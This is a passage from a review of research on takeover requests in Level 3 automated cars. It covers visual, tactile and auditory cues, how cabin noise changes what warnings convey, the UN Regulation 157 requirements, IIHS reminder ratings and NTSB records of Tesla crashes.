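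Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and others in which an LED strip showed the car's manoeuvres and possible hazards throughout the drive. Drivers took over better and watched the road more effectively than when the strip signalled only the takeover request. This suggests that a peripheral cue helps partly by preparing the driver before the request.

*A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces* (Gruden, Tomažič and colleagues, 2022) combined a light strip with a directional sound or vibration. Thirty-six drivers played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a foggy three-lane motorway. The strip, mounted under the dashboard, glowed green while the car drove itself. Six seconds before a roadblock, the half of the strip on the blocked side turned red. Some drivers also heard a horn from that side, and the others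 felt that side of the seat vibrate. If vehicles blocked the whole road, the entire strip turned red and the horn or vibration came from both sides.

Drivers looked at the road about 0.24 seconds sooner with the horn than with the vibration, a borderline significant difference, but they did not take over significantly sooner. The car strayed over the edge or centre line in 16 takeovers with the horn and 12 with the vibration, and crashed in 11 with the horn and 7 with the vibration. Gruden and colleagues count both differences in favour of vibration, but neither was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

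In 93 percent of takeovers, the driver's first response matched the cue, either steering towards the free lane after a one-sided cue or braking after a two-sided one. However, drivers could have chosen the same response by looking at the roadblock. Drivers took control 0.49 seconds later after one-sided cues than after two-sided ones. The two-sided cue always meant a completely blocked road, where braking was the only sensible response, so this delay isn't evidence against directional cues. All 18 crashes happened on completely blocked roads, in a quarter of the takeovers there.

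Every driver had the strip, so the experiment can't show what it added to the horn or the vibration. A driver looking at a phone may not have noticed it turn from green to red, since people distinguish colours poorly at the edge of their vision. Flashing or a clear change in brightness would attract attention more reliably. Gruden and colleagues did not ask how urgent the cues seemed.

### A disk that grows

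An object on a collision course with a person takes up more and more of their view. Many animals, including mice and zebrafish, try to escape when a dark shape grows this way. Park and colleagues therefore reasoned that a growing red disk might make a takeover request feel more urgent.

Growth can also convey the time left. An object of width *w* at distance *d* covers an angle of roughly *w* ÷ *d*. If the distance closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv* ÷ *d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives:

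(*w* ÷ *d*) ÷ (*wv* ÷ *d*²) = *d* ÷ *v*

In principle, a person can judge the time to collision from how quickly an object grows in view relative to its current apparent size, without knowing its actual size, distance or speed. But the growth is hard to see at first. A stationary car 1.8 metres wide covers only 0.4 degrees of the driver's view when the takeover request begins, seven seconds before the collision. It covers 0.9 degrees halfway through and 3.1 degrees with one second left. A disk that exaggerated this growth could make the remaining time easier to see.

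The disk that Park and colleagues tested always grew to full size in one second, however far away the hazard was. Drivers might infer from it that something was approaching, but not how soon it would arrive.

The researchers chose the disk's size and speed using an online test with 49 people, who watched short driving videos in which the disk appeared with a tone. People judged the situation more dangerous when the disk grew once a second rather than twice, and when it was small rather than large. If the disk worked like a real approaching object, a larger and faster one should have seemed more dangerous. The faster disk had to start again halfway through each second, which may have spoiled the impression of something approaching.

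Another 90 people watched videos with the tone alone, the tone and a growing disk, or the tone and a disk that faded into view, then answered questions about what the hazard was and where it was. When the disk appeared at the place of a possible collision, the three groups did equally well. A disk on the opposite side could reduce understanding. People who saw it fade in scored 1.67 points on average, compared with 3.00 for those who only heard the tone. People who saw the growing disk scored 2.33, which was not significantly lower than with the tone alone.

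Finally, 30 people tried the three requests in a driving simulator, about ten per request. They could use their phones until the request came, and the disk always marked the right place. The type of request had no significant overall effect on how well they understood the scene or how dangerous they found it. Park and colleagues then looked at each kind of situation separately. When a car rushed out from the side at a junction, people rated the danger 4.50 out of 5 with the growing disk and 3.95 with the tone alone. They also understood the scene slightly better with the growing disk than with the fading one, but the difference was barely significant.

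The growing disk may make some dangerous situations seem more urgent, but the results of Park and colleagues do not support their stronger claim that it is a powerful tool for fast and appropriate takeovers. They did not analyse steering or braking, and they found no reliable improvement in understanding over the tone alone. The disk also does not show whether the car ahead is slowing or already stopped. When that car was slowing down, nearly everyone knew it was a car, but only 38 percent knew that it was slowing.

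### Marking the hazard on the windscreen

Augmented reality can frame the hazard itself, so the driver doesn't have to work out which object a symbol refers to. *Crying Jaywalker! Notifying Take-Over-Requests and Critical Events* (Pratticò, Valente and Lamberti, 2025) describes an experiment by Karatas and others in which a pedestrian stepping into the road triggered a takeover request. Drivers recognised the pedestrian significantly faster with augmented reality than with a fixed head-up display, and responded better. Some drivers suggested adding a sound.

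Pratticò and colleagues, who work in Turin, tested combinations of a frame and a sound, though mainly for events that required no takeover. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and sat on a moving seat. They watched recorded talks on a central screen during five simulated rides of about 20 minutes. In each ride, four pedestrians crossed the road unexpectedly and the car braked for them by itself. Depending on the ride, people got no notice of the pedestrian, a red box around the pedestrian on the windscreen, a voice saying "Braking! Jaywalker detected", or the box with either the voice or an abstract sound. They then rated the notices from 1 to 7:

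| Notice | Clarity | Urgency | Alerting effect | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Box | 4.86 | 3.65 | 4.43 | 2.26 |
| Speech | 6.00 | 4.60 | 5.82 | 2.86 |
| Box and speech | 6.78 | 5.30 | 6.47 | 3.08 |
| Box and abstract sound | 5.52 | 5.21 | 5.86 | 3.47 |

Adding the box to the voice made the notice seem significantly clearer, more urgent and better at alerting people than the same voice alone, without making it significantly more annoying. No ride used the abstract sound alone, so the study doesn't show whether adding the box to that sound helps.

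The visual box alone did worse than the voice, perhaps because people could see it only by looking through the windscreen. The car also turned the talk down to a tenth of its volume whenever a notice included sound, and that alone could have made people look up. People rated the notices as clear, but nobody tested what they had understood.

Each ride also included three takeover requests, which always combined speech, a two-tone sound and visual messages. People found these requests less urgent in rides with the better pedestrian notices, which included a sound, than in rides with no notices. The effect was small to moderate, and Pratticò and colleagues did not report whether it changed how people took over. The result suggests that a takeover request can lose some of its urgency when the car often gives urgent warnings about events it is handling itself.

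### Explaining a continuous sound

A takeover request can surprise drivers less if they already know that the automation is becoming less reliable. In *Adding visual contextual information to continuous sonification feedback about low-reliability situations*, Chen, Chen and Bisantz (2023) changed the background music in a simulated Level 3 car as the automation's reliability rose or fell. Using sound to convey changing data is called sonification. The music could signal a loss of reliability but not its cause, so the researchers tested whether visual information could convey the cause.

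The study had forty drivers in four groups. One group heard only the music, while the other three also saw possible reasons for the low reliability, recommended actions to prepare for a takeover, or both. Each driver went through six periods of low reliability, two of which ended in a takeover request.

The visual information changed how drivers took in what they saw, but not whether they decided to take over or how quickly they responded to a request. Because one group had only the music, the study directly tested adding visual context to a sound, and it showed no benefit to the takeover. With only 40 drivers, the study could have missed a small benefit. The music may also have already prepared everyone, leaving little for the visual information to improve.

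The type of situation affected drivers' decisions, including whether there was a hazard or another clue on the road. A driver who can see the reason for a takeover through the windscreen may not need a display to explain it, but an explanation might be more useful when a sensor fails, because nothing on the road shows the cause.

### How much detail to show

Colley and colleagues tested how much detail a takeover display should give. In their online study, 225 people watched a one-minute video of an automated drive towards roadworks. The takeover request came 11 seconds before the video ended. Eight groups heard a warning sound and saw a display with one of four levels of detail, and half of these groups also heard a spoken message. A ninth group got no warning of any kind.

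Afterwards, everyone answered four questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit there was, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was. The table gives the average number of correct answers:

| Display | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Reason for the takeover added | 1.16 | 1.20 |
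| Distances, nearby vehicles and speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Similar details, with objects highlighted on the road | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No warning | 1.72 | – |

The amount of detail in the display significantly affected scores, but no display led to significantly higher scores than no warning. Scores may have been higher with the more detailed displays partly because these showed the speed limit, which was the answer to one of the questions. Among people who heard no speech, 64 percent of those whose display included the speed limit but did not highlight objects on the road got that question right, compared with 8 percent of those who saw only the reason for the takeover.

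A display can evidently make people feel better informed without helping them notice more. Those who saw the most detailed display without speech rated their own awareness of the situation significantly higher than those who had no warning, but both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers.

Colley and colleagues conclude that telling drivers they need to take over is enough, but it may not be enough for a driver who has been reading. The participants had no other task and were instructed to follow the whole journey attentively, so they had little awareness to regain. Two of the questions were about the truck and the colour of the vehicle in front, details that would be of little use in deciding how to pass the roadworks. The results are better evidence that a brief instruction or reason doesn't help an attentive person notice more of the scene.

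The four displays averaged 1.44 correct answers without speech and 1.39 with it. Colley and colleagues also write that this reduction was significant, but the only significant effect they report from that analysis is for the amount of detail.

Details may be more useful if they help the driver make a particular choice. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, a picture of a car approaching from behind led to gentler manoeuvres than a plain red circle when each was paired with a vibration. The picture lets drivers decide for themselves what to do. An arrow would leave them less to work out, but they would have to trust that the car had found a safe lane.

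### Clutter, glare and misdirected attention

A windscreen has limited room, and the driver needs most of it to see the road. The windscreen in the Turin study already displayed the car's speed, traffic signs, the arrival time, the next turn, traffic lights and the system's confidence in its own driving. It also had a space for urgent messages and outlined real signs and lights. The red box had to stand out from all of this. The other graphics appeared in every ride, so the study can't show how much they distracted people.

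Large graphics can also hide what the driver needs to see, which is partly why Park and colleagues rejected a bigger disk. In a study that Pratticò and colleagues cite, most people wanted permanently displayed information on the left of the area in front of the driver, away from the centre of their view. A takeover cue may have to appear in the centre for a few seconds, which is easier to justify if the centre is normally clear.

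Glare is harder to study in a simulator, because its screens are much dimmer than direct sunlight. A light strip that drivers can notice on a sunny afternoon could dazzle them at night or reflect in the windscreen, so its brightness would need to adapt to the surrounding light. When researchers compared light strips on the windscreen and the steering wheel, the only significant difference was in how bright they seemed. A strip's position can therefore affect how bright it seems, even if drivers take over equally well.

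The most serious risk is that the cue draws the driver's eyes to itself or to the wrong place. The misplaced disk in Park and colleagues' study is the clearest example. They also cite an experiment by Murata and others in which people had a lot to look at, and a visual warning made of two red lines at the sides of the screen made them slower and less accurate. Colley and colleagues suspect that a moving light, like the one in Yang's experiment, could distract drivers in the same way. Since Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues found no benefit from movement, a still pattern seems the safer choice.

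A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres during a one-second glance at a display. Gruden and colleagues' strip went dark as soon as the driver took over, so it could not draw the driver's eyes from the road during the manoeuvre. But a driver who grabbed the wheel before looking at the strip would miss its information about which side was blocked.

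## Evidence from real roads: noise, rules and crash investigations

Drivers may miss a light strip in sunlight or a beep in a noisy car. Researchers have tested most warning sounds in fairly quiet conditions, but a real car may have music playing, a window open or rain on the roof.

### Fifteen signals on a toll road

*Warning and Message Perception Under Ambient Noise Conditions* (Singer, Lerner and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment for NHTSA in which 34 people drove a small car, a saloon or an SUV at about 60 mph along a smooth toll road in Maryland. Every so often, a speaker on the dashboard played a two-second signal. Drivers pressed a button strapped to a finger when they heard it, then rated from 1 to 7 how noticeable and how urgent it was. They also chose one of four meanings: an urgent crash warning, safety information, information unrelated to safety, or a personal communication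 such as a call or text.

Drivers heard eight non-speech sounds, many based on those in real cars, and three spoken messages. All 11 played at about 65 dBA (decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of human hearing), which is typical of the warnings other researchers had measured in 2013 cars. Four also played at 75 dBA, making 15 signals. Each driver heard all 15 with the windows closed, with jazz playing at their usual music volume, and with both front windows open.

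With the windows closed, cabin noise was 64 to 66 dBA, about as loud as the quieter signals. Music typically raised it to between 70 and 73 dBA, and open windows to between 73 and 76.

Drivers missed about 1 percent of the signals with the windows closed, 15 percent with music and 36 percent with the windows open. These averages include the four louder signals, which drivers nearly always heard, so they must have missed almost half of the quieter ones with the windows open. They missed some of these quieter signals about 90 percent of the time but heard others well, even though a panel had adjusted them all to seem equally loud in quiet conditions. Drivers generally heard sounds with strong components above 1,500 hertz best and those with most of their energy below 1,000 hertz worst. Singer and colleagues call this pattern tentative because the sounds also differed in other ways.

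### Heard but misread

Noise also made many of the quieter signals seem less urgent to the drivers who did hear them. The louder ones mostly kept their urgency, but some of them lost part of their meaning. This table shows how many of the drivers who heard a signal took it for an urgent crash warning:

| Signal | Level | Windows closed | Music | Windows open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female voice: "Warning, warning" | 75 dBA | 82% | 58% | 38% |
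| Female voice: "Warning, warning" | 65 dBA | 44% | 37% | 9% |
| Blind-spot warning (bursts of fast beeps) | 75 dBA | 65% | 61% | 47% |
| Blind-spot warning (bursts of fast beeps) | 65 dBA | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| Collision warning (20 fast, high beeps) | 75 dBA | 47% | 55% | 35% |
| Collision warning (20 fast, high beeps) | 65 dBA | 18% | 17% | 26% |

The figures for the louder signals are more reliable because nearly everyone heard them. Some of the figures for quieter signals with the windows open come from very few people. For example, 67 percent took a male voice saying "Warning, warning" for a crash warning and 33 percent took it for a personal communication, which looks like two people and one person.

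Even with the windows closed, making the blind-spot beeps ten decibels louder more than doubled the share of drivers who took them for a crash warning. Turning a warning down to make it less annoying may therefore change what drivers think it means.

Drivers rarely recognized another collision warning, made of lower-pitched beeps, even with the windows closed to limit noise. Only 3 percent took it for a crash warning, while 39 percent thought it was a personal communication. The driver in the blocked-lane example might check the phone on hearing such a sound.

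Singer and colleagues cite guidance that a warning should be at least 15 decibels louder than the surrounding noise but no louder than 90 decibels. In the small car with its windows open, a warning can't meet both limits, because it would have to reach 91 decibels to be 15 above the noise. Instead of making every warning louder, a car could measure the cabin noise and adjust the volume to match, so that the warning isn't needlessly harsh on a quiet road.

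The drivers in this experiment were listening for signals and knew another would come soon. They were also driving manually, with no phone or film to distract them. A Level 3 driver who isn't expecting a request could miss more signals, although a real request would also include a visual signal, which this experiment left out.

### The same sounds through headphones

Researchers can't schedule heavy rain for a road test, so Singer, Lerner and colleagues recorded the noise inside a Toyota Camry and played it through headphones to people doing a simple steering task (*Crash Warning Interface Metrics*, 2015).

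They first repeated the road experiment in the laboratory with 24 new people. The average urgency ratings for the 15 signals correlated at 0.94 or more with those from the road in every noise condition, and the judgments of meaning at 0.87 or more. The correlation for detection with the windows open was weaker, at 0.64. People in the laboratory heard most signals nearly every time and two signals hardly ever, probably because the recorded noise was steadier than real wind. The method therefore works well for comparing what sounds convey, but less well for predicting how often drivers will miss them.

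Next, 36 people heard 15 signals at 70 dBA against seven kinds of noise. A concrete road surface made almost no difference to average urgency. Open front windows and heavy rain did the most harm, but not to the same sounds:

| Signal | Urgency on smooth asphalt, windows closed | Front windows open | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female voice: "Warning, warning" | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Male voice: "Warning, warning" | 6.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
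| Tone meeting all four criteria for an alarm | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Constant two-second tone | 4.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The spoken warnings were the most vulnerable to noise. Singer and colleagues suggest that a spoken warning gets its urgency from its words, so it stops being urgent when people can't understand them. A warning that works in one kind of noise can apparently fail in another. Noise from open windows barely affected the tone that met the four criteria from the sorting experiments, but rain weakened it. Rain also weakened the female voice far more than the male one, whereas Bazilinskyy and de Winter's listeners had found a female voice easier to understand in noise.

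The last experiment played six signals at 65, 70 and 75 dBA to 24 people. Extra volume made the signals seem only a little more urgent in a quiet cabin but much more urgent in heavy rain, which supports adjusting the volume to the noise. The female voice was the least annoying of the very urgent signals, but it was also among the easiest for noise to ruin.

Summarizing all four experiments in *In-Vehicle Noise Alters the Perceived Meaning of Auditory Signals*, Lerner, Singer and colleagues add that noise made some mild signals seem more related to safety. If urgent sounds seem less urgent in noise while mild ones seem more important, the warning levels become more alike, and a driver who can tell three levels apart in a quiet simulator may hear only two on a wet motorway.

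### What a Level 3 car must do

The main international rules for takeover requests are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The version described here took effect in January 2023. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, the next four supplements covered matters such as data recording and lane changes and did not change the takeover request.

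The regulation calls the request a "transition demand" and sets out this sequence:

| Time since the request began | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal, plus a sound, a signal the driver can feel, or both |
| 4 seconds at the latest | A stronger request, which must include a signal the driver can feel unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop |

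The request itself can therefore be silent, for example an icon and a vibrating seat, but the car must then sound a signal when the system switches off. If the request includes a sound, that sound must be "loud and clear". The regulation doesn't specify a minimum decibel level, pitch, rhythm or wording.

The visual signal must convey more meaning, with a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The instruction to take over must be "intuitive and unambiguous". Manufacturers have to demonstrate this to the body that tests the car, but the rules on driver information don't set a minimum share of drivers who must understand the instruction.

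While the car drives itself, it must also show an easily noticed peripheral cue near the driver's line of sight to the road, for instance on the rim of the steering wheel. This cue must change when the takeover request begins, perhaps by changing colour or starting to flash. Any flashing must be slow, to avoid alarming the driver unreasonably. Research on urgency coding would suggest fast flashing for an emergency, but slow flashing makes sense for a request that gives the driver ten seconds to take over.

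The regulation does not generally require a takeover warning to indicate its cause. The car's data recorder must distinguish eight causes, including a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as missing lane markings, a system failure and an unfastened seat belt. The driver must get a visual signal if there is a failure, but may otherwise see the same hands-and-wheel symbol each time. For an unfastened seat belt, the car may use the seat-belt reminder in place of the takeover sound, so in this one case the driver could learn the cause by ear.

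### A different kind of deadline

In the blocked-lane example, a car that met these rules would have to brake by itself rather than rely on a driver who is still putting down a phone, because the system must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. At 120 km/h, the car's sensors must have a range of at least 130 metres. The car would reach a stationary vehicle at that distance in 3.9 seconds, too soon for a seven-second time budget. But if it braked at 5 m/s², the rate on which the regulation bases this range, it would stop in 111 metres.

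The system must also keep driving while it waits for a response. For a planned event, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres in the first ten seconds of the request and needs another 139 to stop at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre. Unless the car slows down earlier, the request must begin at least 470 metres before the end of the permitted stretch.

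Simulator trials in which the car would hit something after seven seconds are therefore harsher than most of what the regulation allows. They are closer to a severe failure, such as a loss of power, when the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. In ordinary requests, a delay of a second or two matters less than whether the driver is one of the few who miss the request entirely. The slowest drivers in Naujoks and colleagues' study took more than five seconds to put their hands on the wheel, even with a tone. The stronger request at four seconds suits such drivers well, particularly because it adds a signal they can feel even when music is playing.

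Before the car hands over control when the driver takes the wheel, it must also check that the driver is attentive. A driver who is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors counts as attentive. This check is stricter than the takeover button in some simulator trials, but it doesn't test whether the driver understood the warning.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Regulation No. 157 remains in use, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists further changes to its approval procedures, due for a vote in March 2027.

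### One car's sequence

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system approved under Regulation No. 157, in Germany in 2022. According to the company's press material, the car prompts the driver with increasing urgency to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. It then places an emergency call and unlocks the doors so rescuers can get in.

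This sequence compensates for a request that the driver misses or doesn't understand. It can't do much for a driver who responds promptly but misreads the situation, because the car stops escalating once the driver takes control.

### Reminders to pay attention

Level 2 cars also beep at drivers, but usually to remind them to pay attention. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver remains responsible throughout. A reminder therefore tells drivers to return to a job they should already be doing, whereas a takeover request gives them a job the car was doing until then. The two may sound alike, and both may come with a picture of hands on a wheel, but drivers can satisfy many reminders by looking up or briefly touching the wheel.

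The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates these reminders. For a good rating, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and give visual and audible reminders when the driver's attention leaves the road. Regulation No. 157, by contrast, leaves sound optional for takeover requests.

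The institute published its first ratings in March 2024 and rated none of the 14 systems good. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that one, the Lexus Teammate system, was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings cover all the safeguards, not only the reminders.

The timing of reminders varied widely. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a Nissan system that requires hands on the wheel. It gave audible and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged, then pulsed the brakes after about 21 seconds. Seven systems didn't combine two types of alert in the first 15 seconds. Alexandra Mueller, who led the programme, said in the IIHS press release (2024) that many systems lack reminders early and forceful enough to rouse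 a driver whose mind is wandering.

These criteria concern salience (how soon and how strongly drivers notice a signal), but they don't test whether drivers know what the signal means. This matters less for a reminder than for a takeover request, because "watch the road" is nearly always the right message, and a driver who looks up for any reason has done most of what the reminder is meant to achieve.

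### What crash investigations can show

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published detailed records of alerts in two fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Earlier in both trips, the car had reminded the driver to hold the wheel.

In 2016, a Tesla Model S in Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, during which the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It had displayed a visual reminder seven times, and six of those times a chime followed. After these reminders, the driver's hands returned to the wheel for one to three seconds. The driver clearly noticed the signals and knew how to stop them, but they did not get the driver to keep supervising the car.

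The second crash happened in Mountain View, California, in 2018, when a Tesla Model X steered into a damaged barrier between two motorway lanes. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. In that time the car had given two visual reminders and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on a phone.

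Neither car recognised the danger, so neither gave a collision warning before the impact. The crashes therefore provide little evidence about whether drivers understand urgent sounds. They are better evidence that a driver can learn to respond to a reminder without fulfilling its purpose.

Even when a crash follows a warning, investigators can't isolate the effect of the sound. The driver usually got a visual alert at the same time, and investigators can't replay the event without the sound. They also seldom hear about drivers who got the same warning and avoided a crash. A file may show that a driver braked one second after a chime, but not whether the driver was responding to the chime or to the road.

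### Level 3 drivers in everyday traffic

As of late 2026, there is very little published evidence on how owners of Level 3 cars respond to takeover requests in ordinary driving. The study of eight Dutch assessors came close to these conditions because it took place in real traffic, but their car only seemed to drive itself.

The cars should hold some of the missing data. Under the United Nations regulation, they must record every takeover request and its cause, each time the driver switches the system off, and the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre. With enough of these records, researchers could work out how often drivers fail to respond in time and whether some causes lead to more failures. But access depends on national law, and new records eventually overwrite old ones.

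The required records are also too coarse to answer many of the questions studied in simulator trials. They give times in whole seconds, which may be off by a second, whereas adding a signal or changing a sound often changed response times by less than half a second. They don't have to include which sound played, how noisy the cabin was or where the driver was looking, and they can't show what the driver thought had happened. A manufacturer could fill much of this gap by giving otherwise identical cars different takeover sounds, logging responses more precisely, and asking drivers shortly after each takeover what they thought the request was for.
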